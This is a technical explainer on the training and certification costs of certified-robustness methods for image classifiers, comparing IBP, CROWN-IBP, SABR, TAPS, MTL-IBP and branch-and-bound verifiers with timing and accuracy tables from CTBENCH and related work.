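CROWN-IBP normally uses its linear pass only during warmup, when the perturbation size ε grows from zero to its target. As ε grows, the method shifts the weight in the loss from the linear bounds to the interval bounds, and it finishes with pure IBP. It ends with the looser interval bounds because tighter bounds tend to make the loss change more abruptly as the network's parameters change, which makes gradient descent work less well. CIFAR-10 at the small radius of 2/255 is an exception, where Shi and colleagues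 certified 56.4% of images when they kept the linear bounds to the end, compared with 52.9% for their best interval training. With loss fusion, the same linear training certified only 39.6%.

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had already trained networks with linear bounds in 2017, but they computed these bounds for every hidden neuron as well as the output, which takes about one pass per neuron for each image. For a network with 65,000 neurons, one epoch on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would need more than three billion passes. At 0.1 milliseconds per pass, that would take almost four days, not counting the time to compute gradients. CROWN-IBP avoids nearly all of this work by using interval bounds for the hidden layers.

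### Measured time per epoch

Shi and colleagues timed standard training, IBP and CROWN-IBP with loss fusion on one RTX 2080 Ti. The table gives seconds per epoch, with the multiple of standard training time in brackets. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network.

| Data set and network | Standard | IBP | CROWN-IBP during warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-7 | 30.0 | 54.8 (1.8) | 78.5 (2.6) |
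| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 43.7 | 114.7 (2.6) | 170.7 (3.9) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 38.7 | 102.7 (2.7) | 183.3 (4.7) |
| Tiny ImageNet, CNN-7 | 282.2 | 431.4 (1.5) | 663.8 (2.4) |
| Tiny ImageNet, Wide-ResNet | 270.2 | 399.8 (1.5) | 592.1 (2.2) |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNeXt | 197.2 | 430.5 (2.2) | 883.1 (4.5) |

The multiples for CROWN-IBP are no higher with Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes than with CIFAR-10's ten, so loss fusion keeps the cost from growing with the number of classes, as intended. The estimates of 2T and 4T are about right on average, but individual networks differ from them by a factor of up to almost two. Multiples below the estimate probably reflect work that doesn't depend on the bounds, such as loading images. One reason for higher multiples is batch normalization, which rescales each layer's values to a stable mean and spread. It takes the mean and spread from the clean images,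 so a bounded step also needs a clean forward pass.

Software can affect training time more than the method does. For *FullCert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) wrote their own library for training with intervals. A small network took 7.6 seconds to train on a toy data set of points in the plane, about 15 times as long as the 0.5 seconds for ordinary training in PyTorch, a standard library. On images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, an epoch took 2 seconds instead of 0.38, about five times as long. In theory the bounds add only a constant factor, and Lorenz and colleagues attribute the difference to PyTorch being more heavily optimised.

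Unlike IBP, FullCert also certifies against an attacker who alters the training data, so its weights and gradients are intervals too. Multiplying two interval matrices takes three matrix products, compared with two when the weights are fixed numbers. The arithmetic therefore explains roughly a threefold slowdown, and the rest comes from the implementation.

### Why the perturbation size has to grow slowly

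An untrained network has loose interval bounds. With Xavier initialization, the 33,000-fold widening over five layers turns a perturbation of 8/255 into an uncertainty of about ±1,000 in each class score, and the worst-case loss is then around 2,000. A network that gives all ten classes the same score for every image has a loss of 2.3, because its output intervals have no width. If training starts at the full perturbation size, the easiest way to reduce the loss is therefore to make the scores independent of the image.

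Interval bound propagation (IBP) training tends to switch neurons off, because a neuron that always outputs zero adds no width to the bounds in later layers. A neuron that is off for all images also receives no gradient, so it rarely recovers. In one of Shi and colleagues' experiments without batch normalization, about 91% of the neurons ended up inactive.

A slow warmup avoids this. While ε is close to zero, the worst-case loss is close to the ordinary loss, so the network learns to tell the classes apart. Each small increase in ε then widens the intervals only slightly, so the network can adjust its weights without losing what it has learned.

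Morawiecki and colleagues tested how sensitive IBP is to the schedule for raising ε. They report that Gowal and colleagues raised it over 150 epochs on CIFAR-10. When Morawiecki and colleagues raised ε 2.5 times faster than the original schedule on MNIST, IBP training did not converge. Even with the original schedule, one CIFAR-10 network at radius 4/255 went more than 100 epochs without a single certified test image, although its ordinary test error had fallen to about 20%.

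They added a penalty on the squared width of the intervals in every layer, which directly trains the hidden layers to keep their intervals narrow. With this penalty, the MNIST run with the faster schedule converged. They also report a certified accuracy of 39.9% for a small CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255. That is more than four percentage points above the best result in *CTBENCH*, which appeared six years later, so it needs independent confirmation.

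### From 3,200 epochs to 160

Shi and colleagues made three changes that allow a much shorter warmup:

1. They choose smaller starting weights. For a layer with n inputs, they draw each weight from a Gaussian with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which keeps the average interval width constant from layer to layer. In a layer with 32,768 inputs, the weights start out about 45 times smaller than with Xavier initialization.
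2. They apply batch normalization after every layer except the last, while earlier recipes left it out of some layers. It centres the intervals near zero, so fewer neurons switch off.
3. They add two penalties during warmup. One applies when a layer's average interval is more than twice as wide as the input's, and the other when active and inactive neurons are out of balance. Both fade to zero as ε approaches its target.

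The penalties raise the time per warmup epoch from 54.8 to 64.0 seconds for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, which adds 9% to the whole run.

The table compares Shi and colleagues' recipe with three earlier ones on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, using the epochs and times they list. The earlier runs used four GPUs each and slightly different networks, so the GPU-hours are only roughly comparable.

| Recipe | Bounds | Epochs | GPU-hours | Certified accuracy |
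|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | IBP | 3,200 | 45 | 31.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | CROWN-IBP, no loss fusion | 3,200 | 101 | 33.1% |
| Xu and colleagues, 2020 | CROWN-IBP, loss fusion | 2,000 | 58 | 33.4% |
| Shi and colleagues, 2021 | IBP | 160 | 2.6 | 34.4% |

Most of the saving comes from the shorter schedule, which cuts computation by a factor of 12.5, while dropping the linear bounds cuts it by a factor of only about 1.5. Xu and colleagues used 900 of their 2,000 epochs for warmup. At 4T per step during warmup and 2T afterwards, their recipe takes as much computation as 5,800 epochs of standard training. The 2021 recipe takes 160 epochs at 2T, equivalent to 320 standard epochs. The predicted saving is therefore 18-fold, close to the 22-fold difference in GPU-hours.

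Batch normalization accounted for a large part of the improvement. With batch normalization after every layer but neither of the other changes, IBP certified 33.0% of the images after 160 epochs, about the same as Zhang and colleagues' recipe after 3,200. Without any batch normalization, it certified 30.6%. The new starting weights did not help by themselves (32.4%), but they did when combined with the penalties.

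Shi and colleagues also tried a schedule of 70 epochs, 20 of them for warmup, which takes about 1.1 hours at their measured speeds. With it they certified 31.2% of the images, almost as many as Gowal and colleagues did after 45 GPU-hours of training. On Tiny ImageNet at radius 1/255, Shi and colleagues certified 17.6% after 80 epochs, while Xu and colleagues certified 15.9% after 800.

The 160-epoch recipe takes 2.6 hours, about twice the 1.3 hours of standard training for the same number of epochs. An ordinary classifier may need fewer epochs, so the real difference may be more than a factor of two.

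### Training times in CTBENCH

Mao and colleagues built *CTBENCH* because published comparisons of certified training were often unfair. Training and certification take so long that researchers tended to copy older methods' results from earlier papers, which had used different schedules, verifiers and time limits. *CTBENCH* reimplements the main methods in one library and uses each to train the same network, a CNN-7 with more than ten million weights. The certified methods all use Shi and colleagues' starting weights and warmup penalties. For CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, Mao and colleagues lengthened the schedule to 240 epochs, half of them warmup.

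They also tuned each method separately. For IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.1%. Their library gave 93.2% with the published settings and 93.8% after tuning, so most of the improvement came from tuning.

Tuning multiplies the compute needed, because each setting requires its own training run. Mao and colleagues list six strengths for a penalty on large weights and four ways to balance the clean loss against the worst-case loss. One IBP run on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 takes about three hours, so training all 24 combinations would take about 73 hours. They ruled out some settings in advance to reduce the number of runs.

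The table shows training times for IBP, CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, and PGD adversarial training. Mao and colleagues used an RTX 2080 Ti for MNIST and for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and an NVIDIA L4 for the other two settings.

| Data set and radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | PGD | Certified, IBP | Certified, CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2,100 s | 5,600 s | 15,000 s | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2,600 s | 5,400 s | 11,000 s | 93.8% | 93.9% |
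| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 12,000 s | 27,000 s | 28,000 s | 56.0% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 11,000 s | 21,000 s | 64,000 s | 35.3% | 32.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 67,000 s | 200,000 s | 100,000 s | 19.8% | 22.1% |

CROWN-IBP took two to three times as long to train as IBP. On Tiny ImageNet, the extra 37 hours raised certified accuracy by 2.3 points, and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, about four extra hours raised it by 1.1 points. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP took nearly twice as long as IBP and certified fewer images. Linear bounds are therefore worth trying at small radii, but plain IBP is better at large ones.

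IBP was faster than PGD training in all five settings. At 8/255 it was 5.8 times faster, close to the factor of 5.5 expected if PGD training with ten attack steps takes 11T and IBP takes 2T. The listed settings also include three restarts of the attack, which would raise the expected factor to 15.5 if each one took the full time. IBP's advantage depends on the number of attack steps. Adversarial training with a single attack step also takes about 2T, so IBP would save no time over it. On Tiny ImageNet, where the attack used one step with three restarts, PGD training took only 1.5 times as long as IBP and half as long as CROWN-IBP.

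Mao and colleagues did not time standard training, but Shi and colleagues reported that it took 30 seconds per epoch for a similar network on the same type of GPU. At that rate, 240 epochs would take 7,200 seconds. By that estimate, IBP took about 1.5 times as long as standard training at 8/255, CROWN-IBP about three times as long and PGD about nine times as long.

Under attack at 8/255, the IBP network classified 35.5% of the test images correctly and the PGD network 35.9%. IBP therefore gave almost the same robustness in about a sixth of the training time, and nearly all of that robustness was proven. But the IBP network classified only 48.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 78.7% for the PGD network and 91.3% for a network with standard training.

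## What do training methods that combine attacks with bounds cost?

Several newer methods are meant to recover some of the clean accuracy that interval training loses, while keeping the network certifiable. They use an attack to find a harmful perturbation and apply interval bounds more sparingly. A training step takes from 3T to more than 20T, depending on the method and the attack.

### Why neither intervals nor attacks are enough

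The interval loss can be much higher than the true worst-case loss. In the two-neuron network used earlier to illustrate loose bounds, the true minimum margin is 1.5, but interval bounds give −0.5. With two classes and a margin m, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), so the true worst-case loss is 0.20 and the interval loss is 0.97. Training on the interval loss would keep shrinking weights and switching off neurons even though the network is already robust, a problem researchers call over-regularization.

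In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. An average image activated 26% of the neurons in a network trained with IBP, compared with 36% in one trained with PGD. They also compared the direction in which the interval loss changes the weights with the direction that would improve clean accuracy. The cosine similarity between the two was only 0.56, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

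An attack on the two-neuron network finds the true minimum, so it gives the correct loss of 0.20. But training with even a perfect attack would do little to make a large network easy to verify. After PGD training, interval bounds left 65.5% of the neurons unstable, compared with 1.2% after IBP training. Complete verifiers have to split unstable neurons into cases, so they usually cannot verify a network with this many.

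### COLT

COLT, which Mislav Balunović and Martin Vechev introduced in 2020, trains a network layer by layer. It starts with ordinary adversarial training. It then freezes the first layer, encloses that layer's possible outputs in a region with slanted sides, which fits more tightly than a box, and trains the remaining layers on attacks inside this region. It repeats this one layer deeper each time. Once a layer is frozen, training can no longer adjust it to tighten the bounds in later layers.

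COLT's published results depended strongly on the radius. On CIFAR-10, it certified 60.5% of images at 2/255, almost eight percentage points more than Shi and colleagues' IBP network. At 8/255, it certified only 27.5%, which was more than seven points below the IBP network.

### SABR

Müller and colleagues' own method, SABR, trains all layers together and computes interval bounds only for a small box around an attacked image:

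1. It runs a PGD attack within the allowed radius ε.
2. It chooses a smaller radius λε, where λ is between 0 and 1, and moves the attacked image inwards just far enough for a box of that radius to fit inside the allowed set.
3. It passes the small box through the network with interval bounds and trains on the resulting worst-case loss.

Suppose a pixel value is 102, the attacker may change it by up to two brightness steps, and λ is 0.1. If the attack raises the value to 104, SABR centres the box at 103.8 and lets the value vary from 103.6 to 104. SABR is the same as IBP when λ = 1 and becomes adversarial training as λ approaches zero.

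In the two-neuron network, a box with λ = 0.1 around the attacked point gives a minimum margin of 1.3 and a loss of 0.24, close to the true loss of 0.20.

Shrinking the box reduces the output interval more than proportionally. In trained networks, most neurons are off for a given image. They stay off and add no width when the box is small, but a large box pushes many of them across zero, so they start to add width. Müller and colleagues proved that the average width after a ReLU layer grows faster than the input width when most inputs are negative. They also observed that the output width of the whole network grows roughly exponentially with λ.

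The loss on a small box can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove robustness. The same is true of the other methods below. The certificates are still valid because a verifier computes them after training for the full radius, but the verifier has to be strong. In Mao and colleagues' *CTBENCH*, plain intervals certified only 12% of the images for a SABR network at 2/255. These methods therefore slow down both training and certification.

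### TAPS and STAPS

*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAPS, a method that divides the network into two parts. TAPS uses interval bounds to compute a box that contains every value the first part can output. It then uses PGD, an attack, to search this box for the values that most harm the second part. The errors from the two steps partly cancel, because intervals overestimate the worst case and attacks underestimate it.

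TAPS runs a separate attack for each wrong class because a single attack on the overall loss can end at a point the network classifies correctly, even when it misclassifies another point in the box.

To train both parts together, the method also needs to know how the attacked point would move if the box changed. PGD does not provide a useful gradient for this, so TAPS substitutes a rule. For a value z in an interval [l, u], the gradient with respect to the lower limit is

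$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{z-l}{0.5\,(u-l)}\right)$$

This is 1 if the attack ends at the lower limit, 0.5 if it ends a quarter of the way up, and 0 if it ends at the middle or above. The rule is mirrored for the upper limit. The first part therefore learns to tighten the side of the box closest to where the attack ended.

On a small network, SABR's average error in estimating the worst-case loss was one sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was one fifth of SABR's. But TAPS can correct only errors that arise in the part of the network it attacks. For example, if one splits the two-neuron network after its first layer, the box already contains the impossible point where both neurons equal 2, and an attack inside the box will find it.

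STAPS combines both ideas by starting TAPS from SABR's small box.

### MTL-IBP

MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes the attack loss and the full interval loss separately and averages them with a weight α:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

In *CTBENCH*, the best weight for the interval loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.01 at radius 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. A weight of 0.01 can still matter because interval losses are often very large. An interval loss of 200 would add 2 to the total, almost as much as the loss from guessing among ten classes.

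### The cost of one training step

Let M be the total number of attack steps, including those in repeated attacks from new starting points, and K the number of classes. For TAPS, t is the standard training time of the part bounded by intervals, so the attacked part takes T − t. The table gives *CTBENCH*'s formulas and an example with ten classes, ten attack steps and an attacked part that accounts for 10% of the computation (t = 0.9T).

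| Method | Time per step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2T | 2T |
| PGD | (M+1)T | 11T |
| SABR, MTL-IBP | (M+2)T | 12T |
| TAPS | 2t + K(M+1)(T−t) | 12.8T |
| STAPS | 2t + K(M+1)(T−t) + (M+1)T | 23.8T |

SABR and MTL-IBP need M steps for the attack and 2T for the interval bounds. In TAPS, the bounds for the first part take 2t = 1.8T. For each of the ten classes, the second part needs ten attack steps and one training step. That makes 110 steps of 0.1T each, which adds 11T.

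The time for TAPS depends mostly on where the network is split. If the attacked part accounts for half the computation, a training step takes T + 55T = 56T. With 200 classes, as in Tiny ImageNet, a training step takes about 222T even if the attacked part accounts for only 10% of the computation. Reducing the attack to one step lowers this to 42T, and also reducing the attacked part to 1% lowers it to 6T.

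### Why one attack step is often enough

With a single attack step, MTL-IBP takes 3T instead of 12T. Mao and colleagues used one step for MTL-IBP in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, because more steps reduced certified accuracy.

A single attack step works because certified training makes the network nearly linear around each image. Where no ReLU switches on or off, the network's scores are linear functions of the input. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation of a linear function moves every input value by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of the gradient, so one step of size ε finds it exactly. When Mao and colleagues sampled perturbations of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, only about 1.5% of an MTL-IBP network's neurons switched, and interval bounds showed that no more than 3.4% could.

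At 2/255, the attack used eight steps and twice the radius. The interval loss has a weight of only 1% in this setting, so the attack provides nearly all of the training signal, which may be why a stronger attack helps.

### Training times and accuracies

The table shows *CTBENCH*'s results for CNN-7. The GPU was not the same in every setting, so times are comparable only within a setting.

| Setting | Method | Training time | Relative to IBP | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
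|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 3.3 h | 1 | 67.5% | 56.0% |
| | SABR | 6.7 h | 2.0 | 77.9% | 63.6% |
| | TAPS | 31 h | 9.2 | 74.4% | 61.3% |
| | STAPS | 13 h | 3.8 | 77.1% | 64.2% |
| | MTL-IBP | 10 h | 3.0 | 78.8% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 3.1 h | 1 | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| | SABR | 11 h | 3.7 | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| | TAPS | 9.2 h | 3.0 | 50.0% | 35.3% |
| | STAPS | 28 h | 9.0 | 51.5% | 35.1% |
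| | MTL-IBP | 6.1 h | 2.0 | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19 h | 1 | 26.8% | 19.8% |
| | SABR | 31 h | 1.6 | 30.6% | 21.0% |
| | TAPS | 78 h | 4.2 | 28.6% | 21.6% |
| | STAPS | 92 h | 4.9 | 30.6% | 22.3% |
| | MTL-IBP | 42 h | 2.2 | 36.0% | 27.7% |

At 2/255, the combined methods certified five to eight points more than IBP and were seven to eleven points more accurate on clean images. SABR gained 7.6 points of certified accuracy with 3.3 extra hours of training, while TAPS gained 5.3 points with 27 extra hours. STAPS and MTL-IBP scored less than a point higher than SABR, and when averaged over three training runs, the three methods were within 0.4 points of each other.

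At 8/255, all four methods came within 0.2 points of IBP's certified accuracy, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The extra training still raised clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP gained 5.8 points with three more hours. The best settings at this radius were also close to IBP. SABR used a box with 70% of the full radius, compared with 10% at 2/255, and MTL-IBP gave half of the weight to the interval loss. Training at a large radius seems to need most of the regularization that these methods were designed to remove.

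On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP gained 7.9 points for 23 extra hours. STAPS gained only 2.5 points for 73.

The formulas predict some of these times well. With one attack step from each of three starting points, MTL-IBP should take 5T, or 2.5 times as long as IBP. It took 2.0 times as long on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 2.2 times as long on Tiny ImageNet. Adding the measured times for TAPS and PGD training at 8/255 gives 27 hours for STAPS, close to the measured 28. TAPS was slowest at 2/255 because its attacked part contained five of the network's six ReLU layers in that setting, compared with one in the others.

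For long attacks, measured times are a better guide than the formulas, which greatly overestimate training time. SABR at 8/255 used ten steps from three starting points, which should take 32T, or 16 times as long as IBP, but it took only 3.7 times as long. SABR was also faster than PGD training, although by the formulas it should have been slightly slower.

### The cost of tuning

Each method has its own settings to tune, such as λ or α, in addition to the learning rate and schedule. In *CTBENCH*, Kaulen and colleagues ran grid searches of up to 250 runs. An MTL-IBP run on CIFAR-10 takes ten hours on an L4, so 250 runs would take 2,500 hours.

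Kaulen and colleagues instead chose settings with an automatic search guided by the results of earlier runs. They trained 300 networks for each method and radius to find the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. The table gives the search time on H100 GPUs and the accuracies of one of the networks found, chosen for its high certified accuracy.

| Setting | Method | Search time | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
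|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 96 h | 69.2% | 56.0% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 318 h | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| | SABR | 227 h | 80.2% | 64.4% |
| | MTL-IBP | 237 h | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 159 h | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 457 h | 52.5% | 34.4% |
| | SABR | 297 h | 54.9% | 35.0% |
| | MTL-IBP | 340 h | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 758 h | 32.1% | 21.6% |
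| | CROWN-IBP | 1,568 h | 30.8% | 22.2% |
| | SABR | 1,495 h | 40.6% | 28.9% |
| | MTL-IBP | 1,577 h | 39.8% | 30.7% |

The times exclude the final check of the best networks with a complete verifier, which at 2/255 took another 1,590 hours for SABR and 226 hours for IBP.

Better tuning changed the ranking most on Tiny ImageNet, where SABR went from about a point behind CROWN-IBP to almost seven points ahead. At 2/255, SABR caught up with MTL-IBP, and CROWN-IBP closed almost half of its gap to them. Another SABR network at that radius reached 82.0% clean accuracy and 64.1% certified accuracy. At both small radii, MTL-IBP kept a small lead in certified accuracy, while SABR had higher clean accuracy.

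MTL-IBP's lead over IBP still depended on the radius. It was more than eight points at 2/255 and nine on Tiny ImageNet, but MTL-IBP had no lead at 8/255. At that radius, IBP and CROWN-IBP were even among the best choices for operators who want higher clean accuracy, so Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. They did not test TAPS or STAPS, which might also improve with better tuning.

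All of these accuracies are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test set, as is common. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate validation images, results were worse for every method at 2/255 and for nearly all at 8/255. The search also used a fast incomplete verifier to rank networks. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, that ranking agreed only weakly with the complete verifier's (a rank correlation of 0.33 over ten networks), so the search may have missed better settings.

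An operator with less compute can start from published settings and vary only α. Kaulen and colleagues tried this for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 with 20 values of α, which took a fifteenth as many runs as the full search. The networks were competitive with those from the full search at 8/255 but somewhat worse at 2/255. This approach requires good published settings for a similar task, which may not exist for a new data set.

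## How much GPU time does it take to certify a test set with a complete verifier?

Simple bounds prove little about networks trained on a mixture of attacks and bounds, so researchers certify them with a complete verifier. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images this way took 5 to 83 hours on one GPU, depending on the radius and training method. Much of that time often goes to a few dozen or a few hundred images that the verifier leaves undecided.

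### Branch and bound

Linear bounds are loose only at unstable neurons, where a pair of lines replaces the ReLU. Branch and bound picks one such neuron and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases. In each case the ReLU is exactly linear, so the bounds tighten. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, the case is verified. Otherwise the verifier splits another neuron.

Take the two-neuron network from the discussion of linear bounds, but lower its constant from 3.5 to 2.5:

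$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad m = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$$

When both inputs are between −1 and 1, the true minimum margin is 0.5, but linear bounds guarantee only a margin of at least −0.5. Branch and bound closes this gap.

| Case | Lower bound on m | Its minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 | split z₁ |
| z₁ off | 1.5 − z₂/2 | 0.5 | proved |
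| z₁ on | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 | split z₂ |
| z₁ on, z₂ off | 2.5 − z₁ | 0.5 | proved |
| z₁ on, z₂ on | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 | proved |

The three proved cases cover every input, so the network is certified after five bound computations. The method is complete because, if a case is still unproved after the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear within that case and a linear program can find the exact minimum. If that minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

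### Why the worst case is exponential

With k unstable neurons, up to 2^k combinations of on and off are possible. The CNN-7 network in *CTBENCH* has roughly 230,000 ReLU units for CIFAR-10. After MTL-IBP training at radius 2/255, interval bounds leave 3.4% of them unstable for an average image, or about 7,900. That allows up to 2^7900 combinations, a number with more than 2,300 digits. In practice the search tree is far smaller, because most cases get a positive bound after a few splits.

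Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition that shows why no known method avoids this worst case. It turns logical formulas into small ReLU networks, each of which has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of true and false values satisfies its formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve this satisfiability problem quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

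Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, makes a network harder to verify by increasing the number of unstable neurons without changing the function the network computes. Running time therefore depends on how the weights represent the function as well as on the function itself.

### Many cases at once on a GPU

α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB compute linear bounds, mostly with matrix multiplications, because solving a linear program for every case would be slow. All cases of one problem share weights and differ only in their neuron limits and splits, so a GPU can process them in large batches.

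The bounds also have to take the splits into account. Suppose that a case assumes z ≥ 0 for some neuron, and that g(x) is the current linear lower bound on the margin. For any β ≥ 0, subtracting βz can only lower g on the inputs that belong to the case. This gives

$$\min_{x \in S,\; z(x) \ge 0} g(x) \;\ge\; \max_{\beta \ge 0} \; \min_{x \in S} \left[ g(x) - \beta\, z(x) \right]$$

For example, let g = 0.5 + x and z = x, with x between −1 and 1. Ignoring the split gives a bound of −0.5, while β = 1 gives 0.5. α,β-CROWN adjusts both β and the slopes α of the lower lines by gradient ascent. Any value of β gives a valid bound, so the program can stop after a few steps.

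A faster GPU lets a verifier search only slightly deeper in the same time. If a GPU could bound 1,000 cases per second, it could bound a million within a 1,000-second limit, enough for a complete binary tree about 19 levels deep. A GPU ten times as fast would add only three levels. Reducing the number of cases can save much more time.

### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane is an inequality that holds for every real input but that the linear bounds violate. In the example, the upper lines let ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) reach 3, although no input takes the sum above 2. Adding the inequality

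$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) \le 2$$

proves m ≥ 0.5 without any split, so one bound computation replaces five.

MN-BaB obtains such inequalities by bounding small groups of neurons jointly. α,β-CROWN can also infer them from finished cases. Once it has proved the case in which two particular neurons are both on, it can exclude that combination from the rest of the tree, because no counterexample can have both on. Cutting planes take time to find and slow down each bound computation. A set of cuts that doubles the time per case has to remove more than half of the cases to save time.

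Clip-and-Verify, which the developers of α,β-CROWN added to the verifier in 2025, uses each split to rule out inputs, then tightens the neuron limits over the inputs that remain. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and two neurons compute x − 0.2 and x + 0.5. Both are unstable. When the first neuron is on, x is at least 0.2, so the second is at least 0.7 and needs no split. Tightening the limits this way removes whole branches of the tree.

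In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers report that clipping cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half when they verified neural Lyapunov functions, which prove that a controller keeps a system stable. These networks often have only a few inputs, so the saving may be different for images.

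### Certification times in CTBENCH

Mao and colleagues start with interval bounds, the fastest method, then try CROWN-IBP bounds, and use MN-BaB only for the images that remain, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives the total certification time for each CNN-7 network. The figure in brackets, calculated from the published accuracies, is the number of images left with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

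| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 36 h (11) | 5.3 h (20) | 1.4 h (2) |
| CROWN-IBP | 53 h (17) | 5.6 h (18) | 3.6 h (17) |
| SABR | 44 h (195) | 18 h (77) | 5.0 h (20) |
| TAPS | 31 h (135) | 11 h (44) | 4.2 h (13) |
| STAPS | 83 h (188) | 12 h (43) | 7.2 h (26) |
| MTL-IBP | 75 h (328) | 16 h (61) | 1.4 h (76) |

At radius 8/255, undecided images account for almost all of the time. The MTL-IBP network left 61 images undecided. At 1,000 seconds each, these would take 17 hours, and the whole run took 16. The other five networks show the same pattern. The images that the verifier can settle must therefore take little time on average. A limit of 100 seconds would probably have reduced the 16 hours to about two and lost few proofs.

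For the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, few images take close to the average of 27 seconds. Its 328 undecided images would take 91 hours if each ran to the full time limit. The measured total is 75 hours, so the verifier must have stopped early on some of them. Most of the other 9,672 images probably took a few seconds or less.

The times for IBP and CROWN-IBP at 2/255 do not fit this pattern. These networks had only 11 and 17 undecided images, which would account for three to five hours, but the listed times are 36 and 53 hours. At 8/255, networks trained with the same methods had about as many undecided images and took less than six hours to verify. An error that made the two listed times ten times too long would explain the difference.

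### Why Tiny ImageNet reverses the ratio

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the MTL-IBP network took 10 hours to train and 75 hours to certify. On Tiny ImageNet, training with MTL-IBP took 42 hours, 29 times as long as certification (1.4 hours). With the other five methods, training on Tiny ImageNet took 6 to 19 times as long as certification. All of these runs used an NVIDIA L4, so the hardware does not explain why certification took longer than training on CIFAR-10 but less time on Tiny ImageNet.

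Longer training is part of the explanation. Tiny ImageNet has twice as many training images as CIFAR-10, and each has four times as many pixels. Over the same 160 epochs, IBP training took 5.6 times as long.

Certifying the Tiny ImageNet test set also takes less work than certifying the CIFAR-10 test set. Both contain 10,000 images, but misclassified images need no proof, and the MTL-IBP network classifies only 36% of the Tiny ImageNet images correctly, compared with 79% on CIFAR-10. The radius for Tiny ImageNet is half as large, so fewer neurons are unstable. The Tiny ImageNet network was also trained with five times as much weight on the interval loss (0.05 instead of 0.01), which makes a network easier to verify.

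The listed 1.4 hours for MTL-IBP still looks too short. The verifier would take 21 hours if it ran to the full time limit on each of the 76 undecided images, so either it stopped early on most of them or the listed time is wrong. Even at 21 hours, certification would take half as long as training.

### What the time buys

Mao and colleagues also report how many CIFAR-10 images each verifier certifies at 2/255. The last column gives the sum of the training time and the time for complete certification.

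| Training method | Intervals | CROWN-IBP bounds | MN-BaB | Training and certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 39 h |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.9% | 54.9% | 57.1% | 60 h |
| SABR | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% | 51 h |
| TAPS | 28.2% | 50.1% | 61.3% | 61 h |
| STAPS | 0.7% | 30.9% | 64.2% | 96 h |
| MTL-IBP | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% | 85 h |

The ranking of the networks depends on the verifier. With interval bounds, the IBP network ranks first and the MTL-IBP network last, while MN-BaB reverses the order. The two fast methods certify at most 54.9% for any network, so every higher result relies on branch and bound.

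For the MTL-IBP network, MN-BaB certified about 4,100 images that the fast bounds had missed, using an average of 66 seconds of GPU time per additional image. For the IBP network, it certified only 142 additional images, at an average of 15 minutes each based on the listed time.

SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP thus shift much of the computation from training to certification. An IBP network reaches 54.2% certified accuracy after 3.3 hours of training and a few seconds of computing interval bounds. MTL-IBP reaches 64.4% but takes 85 hours in total. SABR reaches 63.6% in 51 hours, 34 fewer than MTL-IBP.

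For an operator who wants a certificate for every query, the IBP network may be the better choice, despite its lower certified accuracy.

Trying a second verifier on the images the first leaves uncertified is hardly worthwhile. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, another branch-and-bound program, on one network at 2/255. Both programs certified the same 6,436 images, and only one of them certified another 15. Running both took much longer than running MN-BaB alone.

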